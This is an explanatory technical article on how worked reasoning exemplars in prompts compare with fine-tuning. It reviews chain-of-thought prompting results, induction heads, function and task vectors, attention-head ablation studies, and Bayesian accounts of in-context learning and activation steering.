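# Reasoning exemplars in the prompt as an alternative to fine-tuning

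## Worked examples in a prompt, and how they differ from training

A large language model is a program that continues text. Someone who wants a model to reason in a particular way, such as showing every step of a calculation or checking a contract in the order a law firm prefers, can train it to do so, which changes the model itself. They can also include a few worked examples, with the reasoning written out, in the prompt alongside the question. These examples change the model's output, sometimes by a lot, without changing the model. Since about 2020, researchers have asked how far worked examples can replace training, and the answer has changed as models have improved.

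### Terms and notation

Text enters and leaves a model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A model's *parameters* are the numbers, from millions to more than a trillion of them, that fix how probable it makes each possible next token. Developers set these numbers in *pretraining*: they run the model over a huge body of text and nudge the parameters, again and again, so that the token that really comes next becomes more probable. To get an answer out of the finished model, software picks a next token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. If $x$ is the question, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the answer $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters, then

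$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A language model generates each token from the tokens before it. Writing intermediate steps before the answer can therefore matter a great deal, because the steps become part of the input the model uses to produce the answer.

A prompt and its worked examples must fit in the model's *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had a window of 2,048 tokens. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used prompts of up to 131,000 tokens. Examples that include reasoning fill the window quickly. One of the paper's geometry examples, with its solution, could be about thirty times as long as an example from a task of classifying bank customers' queries.

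*Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower body of data. In fine-tuning by imitation, the developer supplies questions with good answers, and training makes those answers more probable, token by token, much as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the version that has mattered most for reasoning, in which a program checks whether the sum is right or the code compiles, so that nobody has to grade by hand. Low-rank adapters reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training only a small set of added ones. A model whose parameters stay fixed while people use it is a *frozen* model.

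An *exemplar* is one worked example in a prompt. It is a triple $(x, C, y)$ of a question, a *reasoning trace* and an answer, where the trace is the written steps that lead from the question to the answer. (Many papers call the trace a chain of thought and the exemplar a demonstration.) A prompt with $k$ exemplars holds the set

$$D = \{(x_1, C_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, C_k, y_k)\}$$

and, after it, the new question $x$. The format varies. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, the trace is optional, and the exemplars go in as if they were earlier exchanges between a user and the model. A prompt with no exemplars is *zero-shot*, one with a handful is *few-shot*, and one with dozens or hundreds is *many-shot*.

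With this notation the alternatives fit in a small table.

| | Probability of the answer | What changes | What persists after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ | Nothing | Nothing |
| Prompt with exemplars | $p_\theta(y \mid D, x)$ | The input | Nothing, unless $D$ goes in again |
| Fine-tuned model | $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$ | The parameters, from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ | $\theta'$, for every later question |

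The effect in the middle row is called *in-context learning*. "Learning" is a slightly odd word for it because, as van Duijn and colleagues put it, the model loses everything between calls. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because the software around it resends the earlier messages each time. Exemplars therefore use tokens on every call, while fine-tuning requires a training run but then adds nothing to the prompt. But deleting an exemplar undoes its effect immediately, and a single frozen model can serve a thousand users, each with a different set of exemplars.

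The middle row hides a step when the model writes a trace of its own before it answers. Strictly, the probability of an answer is then a sum over all the traces that could come before it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid D, x) = \sum_{C} p_\theta(C \mid D, x)\; p_\theta(y \mid D, x, C).$$

This sum has far too many terms to compute, so in practice the software generates one trace or a few. But the formula separates two ways exemplars can help, which an accuracy score combines. They can make a good line of reasoning more probable (the first factor), or they can change how the model gets from its reasoning to a final answer (the second factor), for instance by setting the format in which it states a number.

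### A prompt with two exemplars

Here is a short prompt of this kind, made up for illustration. The two exemplars come first and the new question last.

> **Question:** A ferry makes 3 crossings a day and carries 40 cars on each. On Sundays it makes one crossing fewer. How many cars can it carry on a Sunday?
> **Reasoning:** On a Sunday the ferry makes 3 − 1 = 2 crossings. Each crossing carries 40 cars, so it can carry 2 × 40 = 80 cars.
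> **Answer:** 80
>
> **Question:** Lena has 50 stamps. She gives away 14 and then buys 2 packets of 6. How many stamps does she have?
> **Reasoning:** After giving some away, Lena has 50 − 14 = 36 stamps. The packets hold 2 × 6 = 12 stamps. Together that makes 36 + 12 = 48.
> **Answer:** 48
>
> **Question:** A baker fills 5 trays with 12 rolls each. Nine rolls burn, and the baker packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does the baker fill?

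Given only the last question, a model of the 2020 generation might have answered "20", which is what comes out if one divides the 60 rolls by 3 and forgets the burnt ones. After the two exemplars, the same model might have continued like this:

> **Reasoning:** The trays hold 5 × 12 = 60 rolls. After 9 burn, 60 − 9 = 51 are left. Packed in threes, they fill 51 ÷ 3 = 17 bags.
> **Answer:** 17

Both continuations are illustrations, not recorded outputs. Neither exemplar mentions baking or contains a division, but the model copies their way of working. It does one operation at a time, states each result in words, and ends with a bare number. A current model would very probably reach 17 without any exemplars, in which case adding them would visibly change only the layout of the answer.

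### From few-shot prompts to reasoning models

The first large test of in-context learning used no reasoning traces. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and gave it as many question-and-answer pairs as its context window would hold, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. With several examples, the frozen model outscored even fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. This was not typical, and Brown and colleagues wrote that few-shot results had so far mostly been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned systems. Few-shot prompting was attractive because fine-tuning needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task, and a model trained on such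 narrow data can pick up accidental regularities. They also found that larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones.

Models still did poorly on problems that take several steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote out the reasoning in eight exemplars by hand and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% with plain question-and-answer exemplars to 56.9% with exemplars that included the reasoning. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. The best earlier result, 55%, came from a GPT-3 that other researchers had fine-tuned on the task and paired with a second model to check its answers.

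PaLM was about three times the size of GPT-3, so this result doesn't show that eight exemplars beat fine-tuning. When both methods used GPT-3, the exemplars scored 46.9%, compared with 33% for the fine-tuned model alone and 55% for the fine-tuned model with its checker. That comparison is also inexact, because the prompting experiment used a later version of GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions.

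Wei and colleagues also tested which features of the traces improved accuracy, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. It solved 6.5% of GSM8K with plain exemplars and 14.3% with traces. When a row of dots replaced the reasoning in the exemplars, the score was 6.4%, so extra room before the answer did not help by itself. When the reasoning came after the answer, the score was 6.1%, which fits the formula for generation given above, since later steps cannot influence the answer. Traces by two other writers scored 15.5% and 17.6%, which suggests that the wording was not critical, at least for this kind of problem.

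The exemplars also helped with problems longer than the ones they showed. In one toy task, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name. The exemplars used two-word names, but PaLM still got 94.8% right on three-word names and 63.0% on four-word names, where plain exemplars failed.

However, traces lowered the scores of most models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, because these models produced fluent nonsense in the style of the exemplars. For example, the GSM8K score of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. Traces also helped little or not at all on problems that need only a single step.

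A few months later a simpler prompt complicated the story. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the exemplars altogether and put the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer. Once the model had written its reasoning, they ran it a second time with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to extract the result. They compared this with exemplars on the same version of GPT-3, on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic word problems:

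| Prompt | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 10.4% | 17.7% |
| Eight exemplars without traces | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| "Let's think step by step", no exemplars | 40.7% | 78.7% |
| Two exemplars with traces | 41.3% | 84.8% |
| Eight exemplars with traces | 48.7% | 93.0% |
| Eight exemplars with traces, plus the sentence | 51.5% | 92.8% |

Eight exemplars raised the GSM8K score by 38.3 percentage points over the bare question, and one generic sentence raised it by 30.3. The share was about the same on MultiArith, roughly four-fifths. So most of what looked like learning from examples was probably the model starting to write out steps, which it could already do. Any effect specific to the exemplars, from their method, level of detail or answer format, has to be in the remaining fifth. Kojima and colleagues also found that exemplars did worse when their type of question did not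 match the task, which suggests that they do more than prompt the model to write out steps.

Developers have since trained that first, large part of the effect into the models. A *reasoning model* has learned in training to write a long trace before it answers, without being asked to. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* describes its o-series models (o3 and o4-mini, now old) as trained to think longer and harder. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, learned to write long traces largely through reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The advice to users changed as a result. According to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*, the company told people to stop writing "think step by step" to such models and to try a prompt without examples first. The programmer Simon Willison found the advice about examples interesting because he considers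 them the most powerful prompting technique he knows.

Studies differ on what exemplars add. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that exemplars mainly set the output format when recent strong models solve maths problems, whereas Chung and colleagues found that reasoning models kept improving as the number of exemplars grew into the dozens and beyond. Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* says that Claude models will follow the pattern of example reasoning in their own traces, but adds that leaving the model free to think as it likes may work better. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is more definite about format, tone and structure, and counts examples among the most reliable ways to steer all three.

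### The steps of the task

The first step in using exemplars for reasoning is to collect traces, which people can write, as Wei and colleagues did, or a model can generate. The next step is to improve them, because the same model can fail with one set of exemplars and succeed with another. When Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them failed to write exemplars that worked, but a third wrote a set that solved the task perfectly. They suggested that a language model might generate the traces and that one could then optimise them against a set of test questions, which is roughly what later work did.

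The next step is to choose which exemplars to show, how many, and in what order. Every question can use the same exemplars, or software can choose them for each question by *retrieval*, which means looking up suitable exemplars in a store. The prompt then has to be tested on questions that were not used to build it, and the results compared with those of the same model without exemplars. This baseline is easy to forget, and Kojima and colleagues pointed out that the original work on traces had not reported it.

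It makes sense to consider fine-tuning only after that. OpenAI recommends the same order on a help page about prompting: zero-shot, then few-shot, then fine-tuning if neither has worked. In that case, the good triples $(x, C, y)$ already collected can also serve as a training set for fine-tuning by imitation.

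## What happens inside the model when it reads exemplars

Exemplars do not change a frozen model's parameters, so they can affect the answer only through the temporary numbers that the model computes as it processes the prompt. By recording these numbers, overwriting some of them and seeing how the output changes, researchers have found two mechanisms that could explain in-context learning. One copies tokens from earlier in the prompt, and the other encodes the task that the exemplars show. Nearly all of this work uses prompts much simpler than a worked maths problem, such as lists of words with their opposites.

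### Attention heads

Most large language models today are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in its input and updates these vectors in a series of layers. At first, a token's vector holds little more than which token it is. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

*Attention heads* move information between tokens. For each token, a head compares that token's vector with those of the tokens up to that point and gives each of them a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It then adds the following to the token's vector:

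$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j W v_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight on token $j$, $v_j$ is a vector that the head computes from token $j$, and $W$ is a matrix fixed by training. The weights determine how much each token contributes to the head's output, and $W v_j$ determines the content of that contribution. Because the model adds the heads' outputs together, a researcher can delete one head's output, or replace it with the output that head had on a different prompt, and let the rest of the model run as usual. The smallest model in Pythia, a family of open models made for this sort of research, has 48 heads in 6 layers. Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has 1,024 heads in 32 layers.

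### Induction heads

An *induction head* continues repeated sequences. If A B occurred earlier in the text and A has just come up again, the head makes B more probable as the next token. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a tiny transformer with two layers of one head each on such a task and worked out the mechanism from its parameters. On a sequence A B ... A, it goes like this:

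1. At B, the first-layer head puts its weight on the previous token and copies the identity of A into B's vector.
2. At the second A, the second-layer head looks for an earlier vector that contains a copy of A, and finds the one at B.
3. The second-layer head copies the identity of B to the current position, and the model predicts B.

This mechanism needs more than one layer because the vectors of B and the second A have nothing in common at the start. Ordinary training produces it without anyone building it in, and the tiny model's training loss dropped just as the mechanism formed.

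Induction heads could help with exemplars. In the previous section's prompt about ferries and stamps, copying would reproduce the layout, since a colon follows "Reasoning" every time. But copying could also lead to a wrong answer, because after the last "Answer:" an induction head would favour 80 or 48, the answers to the other two questions.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads are the main source of in-context learning. In small models made only of attention layers, in-context learning improved at the point in training when induction heads formed, and it got worse when the researchers removed them. However, Olsson and colleagues did not measure in-context learning by accuracy on exemplars. They used the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next,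 and compared it at two positions in ordinary text:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

A strongly negative score means the model predicts the 500th token much better than the 50th, so it must be using the text in between.

### Function vectors

Copying from the prompt cannot fully explain how a model uses exemplars. In the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", the right answer is "light", which appears nowhere in the prompt. In 2023 two groups found that a model condenses such exemplars into a vector that represents the task, and that this vector can make the model perform the task even after the exemplars are removed.

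Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built theirs from the outputs of a few attention heads and called it a *function vector*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that show the same task $t$, record each head's output at the last token, and average it over the prompts. The average $\bar{a}^t$ loses most of what is specific to single words and keeps what the prompts share.
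2. Shuffle the answers among the exemplars, so that "hot" might be paired with "night". The prompt now has the right format but no longer shows the task.
3. In a shuffled prompt, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much this helps. Repeat for every head.
4. Add up the averages of the heads that helped most. This sum is the function vector.

With $\tilde{p}$ for the shuffled prompt and $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ for the model's output for the correct answer $y$, the score in step 3 is

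$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y].$$

A researcher can add the function vector to the vector of the last token in a prompt that has no exemplars. Given only "big", the model then answers with an opposite. Todd and colleagues got the strongest effects in the middle layers. The vectors often contained information about the kind of output the task calls for, but this information alone was not enough to rebuild them.

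Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the whole vector at the final arrow of a prompt like "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", rather than selecting individual attention heads, and inserted it at the arrow of "big →". The original prompt never mentioned "big", so the vector can't simply contain the answer.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the second method on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Average accuracy over a range of word and letter tasks was 10.3% without exemplars, 72.3% with an inserted vector, and 81.5% with four real exemplars in the prompt.

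### Which heads matter for few-shot accuracy

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models: seven sizes of Pythia, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The smallest had 70 million. They gave every head two scores. One was $S_{FV}$, averaged over many tasks. For the other, the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ followed by the same 50 again, $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. An induction head at $r'_i$ should put its weight on $r_{i+1}$, the token that came next the first time, so the score adds up these weights:

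$$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

They averaged this over 1,000 random sequences and scaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

Yin and Steinhardt classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads, and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads typically had similarly high function-vector scores.

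In their main experiment, Yin and Steinhardt removed attention heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten exemplars in each prompt. They had used other tasks to score the heads. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over the whole set of tasks, so that it no longer carried anything specific to the prompt. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads at a time. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did.

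That second result could be due to the correlation, since a list of the top induction heads includes some that also help to form function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment with "exclusion": when they removed induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy a lot, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size.

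Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason Olsson and colleagues concluded otherwise. They also computed the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and in models with more than 345 million parameters it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although less so as models grew. This makes sense because induction heads are good at predicting the names and phrases that recur in ordinary text, while answering "light" after "dark →" takes a different ability. The earlier work also relied on small models and did not control for the correlation. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

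The two mechanisms may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps the model learn the more abstract mechanism, but they note that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

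The accuracy finding is fairly solid for these models, since it held in all 12. How far it applies to current models is less certain, because none of the 12 was a reasoning model, and Llama 2, the most recent of them, had unusually low function-vector scores.

### Recognising the task and learning the mapping

To classify film reviews from exemplars, a model has to identify the possible labels, "positive" and "negative", and match each review to the right one. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, call the first task recognition and the second task learning, and found that different attention heads perform them.

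Each token $y$ that the model can produce has a direction $u_y$, and the further the final vector points in that direction, the more probable the token becomes. The directions of all the possible labels together span a small space. If $P$ is the projection onto this space, $a$ the output of a head, and $y^*$ the correct label, the two scores are

$$\text{TR}(a) = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{TL}(a) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a^\top (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}.$$

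An attention head with a high recognition score (TR) pushes towards the labels in general, while one with a high learning score (TL) pushes from the wrong labels towards the right one.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of removing attention heads on seven classification datasets, mainly with Llama 3 8B. When they removed the top 3% of recognition heads, the share of answers that were possible labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. When they removed the top learning heads, the model still mostly answered with one of the labels, but accuracy dropped by about 30%. They also scrambled the letters of the exemplar texts, which leaves the labels readable but makes the mapping from text to label impossible to learn. As expected, removing the learning heads then made almost no difference.

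Induction heads overlapped strongly with recognition heads in this test, and removing them hurt accuracy badly. The apparent conflict with Yin and Steinhardt may come from the choice of tasks. Yang and colleagues used only classification tasks here, where the answer is a word already in the prompt, so the model can rely heavily on copying. Part of the drop in accuracy may also be due to the overlap between induction heads and other useful heads.

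Yang and colleagues also tested free writing. They asked the model for short film reviews with a given sentiment and inserted vectors made from either recognition heads or learning heads. Vectors from learning heads improved the reviews the most, whereas vectors from recognition heads had worked better in classification. A reasoning trace is more like a review than a label, so this small experiment may be the part of the paper most relevant to exemplars with reasoning.

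### What a single vector cannot carry

Dong and colleagues argue that an inserted task vector works like one exemplar, blended from all the exemplars in the original prompt. If so, there should be tasks that several exemplars can convey and one vector can't. They derived an example from a simplified transformer. Suppose that words are vectors and that the task is a matrix $W$ with $y = Wx$. With a single exemplar, the simplified model can only form a matrix of rank one, whose outputs all lie on one line. Now take a task that runs in both directions, such as changing a small letter to a capital and a capital to a small letter. It needs $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$. Both vectors then lie on the same line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$, and

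$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2 x.$$

This leaves only $c = 1$, which is plain copying, or $c = -1$, which is reversal. Every other two-way task should fail.

Real models are more complicated than this, but Llama-7B behaved much as predicted:

| Task | One way: ten exemplars | One way: task vector | Both ways: ten exemplars | Both ways: task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → A | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
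| go → going | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| dog → dogs | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| hello → hola | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |

On the first task, the vector often produced the right letter in the wrong case. Task vectors did work for copying letters (98%) and, less well, for antonyms (73%, against 83% with exemplars), a task that roughly requires reversal. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) describes a similar limit in function vectors, which took effect mainly at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and captured only a limited part of tasks that combine independent subtasks.

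Heads that respond to the exemplars don't all push towards the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and a fifth pair to label. Some of the heads that were sensitive to the labels raised the probability of the correct answer (*writers*), and others lowered it (*cancellers*). Removing the cancellers improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. In one combination, removing only the writers and removing only the cancellers had clear, opposite effects, but removing both left the average support for the correct answer almost unchanged. An experiment that treats all such heads as one group could therefore miss their effects.

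The models were only 55–61% accurate on this task, a choice between two labels, so the cancellers may partly reflect a computation that never worked properly. But one group of cancellers supported the correct answer when Wang switched the task to antonyms, so they are not simply defective.

### Exemplars with reasoning traces

Most of the evidence so far comes from short input-output tasks with answers of a word or even a single token. An exemplar with a reasoning trace can run to hundreds of tokens, and so can the model's response. Such exemplars affect the final answer largely through the trace the model writes, so studying the model only as it produces the final answer can miss most of their effect.

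In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) traced the flow of information at each step of the output. They multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which indicates how much a small change in that weight would change the loss on the next token. A large product means that an earlier token strongly influences that step.

They first measured how much a single exemplar can matter. Llama 3 8B answered the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems from the previous section, 45 times, each time with a different worked example in the prompt. Overall accuracy averaged 67.7% and varied little, with only about 4 points between the best and worst exemplars. But the model got different questions right each time. It solved 146 questions with every exemplar, failed 52 with every exemplar, and solved the other 85% with some exemplars but not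 others. Some of this may be fragility, since almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer.

Yan and colleagues examined a sample of 180 cases in which an exemplar made the model fail a question it nearly always solved. In 65 cases the output was repetitive, in 57 it had a faulty reasoning step, and in 41 it had a calculation error. In the other 17, the model carried a fact from the exemplar into the new problem. For instance, one exemplar mentioned jars that hold 160 quarters, and the model used 160 in its solution to a different question.

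Most tokens in an exemplar gather information from their surroundings as they pass through the layers, so that a number comes to stand for its role in the calculation. The distracting tokens behind these errors had gathered little information but still fed directly into the output. Yan and colleagues estimate, from a close look at about 40 cases, that such tokens caused about 60% of the failures. The estimate applies only to questions that the model could normally solve.

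Their remedy is applied while the model runs. If the $i$-th token in the exemplar gives itself more than $1/i$ of its attention in a layer, the share it would get if attention were spread evenly, the method stops the output from attending to that token in that layer. For Llama 3 8B, this affected about 16% of the exemplar's tokens, very often equals signs and the brackets that mark calculations in GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.2% on GSM8K and from 40.9% to 46.9% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so the gain there amounts to 15 more correct answers. With Llama 3 70B, the GSM8K score did not change and AQuA gained one correct answer.

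In a control experiment, Yan and colleagues stopped the model from reading any part of the exemplar while it wrote its output. Distraction went down, but accuracy fell on questions the model had always solved, and the model wrote out its reasoning before the answer less often. So the model probably keeps reading the exemplar as it writes, rather than just condensing it into a task vector at the start. However, cutting all of these connections is drastic and could disturb the model in other ways.

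Attempts to capture reasoning in a vector also suggest that reasoning differs from a word task. In *CoT Vectors*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran models on solved problems with and without the reasoning trace, averaged the difference in the vectors at the answer tokens, and added this average to the model's vectors while it worked on new problems. The average score over four benchmarks rose from 56.4% to 58.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 54.6% to 55.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. These small gains somewhat overstate the benefit, because they come from whichever layer worked best. Averaged over all layers, the inserted vector made the models slightly worse. It failed particularly in the middle layers, where function vectors for simple tasks work best. Wu and colleagues found that the activity there varied a lot from problem to problem, so the problems had little in common for an average to capture.

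Their vectors come from the trace that precedes an answer, not from exemplars in a prompt, so this is indirect evidence. The same is true of *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), which tested whether the outputs of influential heads carry over from one arithmetic problem to another. It took the heads' outputs from a run with a reasoning trace and inserted them into a run on a different problem without one. Over 32 cases, this recovered on average only about 10% of the margin in favour of the answer.

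*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes work in which other researchers linked particular heads in reasoning models to checking results and to backtracking, and could steer the reasoning by adjusting those heads slightly. It also cites a warning that some supposed "reasoning features" may only track the typical wording of a reasoning trace. This is a risk with exemplars too, because a model that copies a trace's phrases can look much like one that copies its method from the outside. None of these studies repeated Yin and Steinhardt's experiment with worked solutions in the prompt, so it remains open whether function-vector heads are as important for worked solutions as for word pairs.

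## Whether learning from a prompt is inference or a form of training

Experiments on attention heads show where a model processes exemplars, but reveal less about what it works out from them. The model may already know the task and use the exemplars only to identify which of its many tasks the user wants. Or it may fit a rule to the exemplars as it reads them, much as training would, and could therefore learn something new. The difference matters for replacing fine-tuning with a prompt, because if exemplars can only select a task the model already knows, no number of them will teach a method it didn't learn in pretraining.

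### Exemplars as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, take the view that exemplars select. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. Here the hypotheses are the kinds of text that the model knows from pretraining. A short biography, for instance, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that recognises a biography early can predict the rest of it better. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" relies on the same ability, although no real biography looks like that. If $\tau$ runs over the tasks the model knows, its prediction is an average over them:

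$$p(y \mid D, x) = \sum_\tau p(y \mid \tau, D, x)\; p(\tau \mid D, x).$$

The exemplars in $D$ help by moving the second factor towards the right task.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. Suppose a model can solve a problem either by the procedure that the exemplars demonstrate or by its usual one, and that the odds are 1 to 9 for the demonstrated procedure before it has seen any exemplars. Suppose also that each exemplar is three times as probable under the demonstrated procedure as under the usual one. This factor of 3 is the *likelihood ratio*. If the exemplars count as independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3 each time, so that after $n$ exemplars they are $3^n / 9$:

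| Exemplars | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds for the demonstrated procedure | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Probability | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

An exemplar that fits both procedures equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and changes nothing, however correct it is.

Real prompts are messier, because a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable in any normal document and tells the model little about the task. Xie and colleagues proved that inference can succeed anyway. Their proof covers artificial text from hidden Markov models, which produce each token from a hidden state that changes at random from step to step. The condition is that the evidence inside an exemplar outweighs the disturbance where exemplars join:

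$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\tau^* \Vert \tau) > \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in an exemplar, $\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how strongly, on average, the $j$-th token favours the right task $\tau^*$ over another task $\tau$, and the two error terms cover the start of the exemplar and the separator before it. If the condition holds for every wrong task, the prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of exemplars grows. Longer exemplars add terms to the sum, and the words of the question count as evidence along with the answer. This would be a reason to expect a model to identify a procedure faster from a written-out trace than from a bare answer, although Xie and colleagues didn't test reasoning traces.

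"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" describes small models trained on about 10 million tokens of synthetic text, generated from five hidden "concepts". Accuracy rose with the number and length of the exemplars. In-context learning failed when the training text came from only one concept, when it was random, and when the prompt used a concept absent from the training text. With four exemplars, changing their order changed accuracy by 10–40%. In some settings a few exemplars did worse than none, perhaps because the unfamiliar layout was distracting at first.

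An LSTM, an older type of network without attention, reached 95.8% accuracy in one of these tests, compared with 84.7% for the largest transformer. So, at least in this artificial setting, the structure of the training text mattered more than attention did.

### Exemplars and steering in one formula

Xie and colleagues worked with artificial text, while Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to Llama 3.1 8B in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Their exemplars were questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", with yes-or-no answers that fitted a particular character, such as a narcissist. As the number of exemplars increased to 128, the probability that the model would answer in character rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off.

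They combined the exemplars with *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal vectors while it runs, much like the function vectors of the previous section. To build the steering vector, they averaged the model's activity over prompts that show the trait and subtracted the average over prompts that don't. Their formula for the odds $o$ in favour of the character is

$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m,$$

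where $N$ is the number of exemplars, $b$ sets the prior odds, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly further exemplars lose force, $m$ is the strength of steering, and $a$ is its effect per unit. Turning the odds into a probability gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, in $N^{1-\alpha}$. Steering acts like a change in the prior because it adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains. The character becomes more probable than not at

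$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

In the worked example above, $b = \log \tfrac{1}{9}$ and $\gamma = \log 3$. With $\alpha = 0$, 2 exemplars produce even odds, as before. With $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, reaching even odds takes 4 exemplars and reaching 9 to 1 takes 16. Steering that triples the odds would then reduce the number of exemplars needed for even odds from 4 to 1.

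Bigelow and colleagues fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to part of their data. On steering strengths they had left out, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities, and the predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. The pattern was similar on a sentiment task where the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings.

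The fit is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model computes anything like Bayes' rule. If the evidence were independent, $\alpha$ would be 0, and the discount comes from earlier observations of how models behave rather than from the theory. The formula also describes only averages over many prompts and only choices between two options. Very strong steering broke the pattern, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini.

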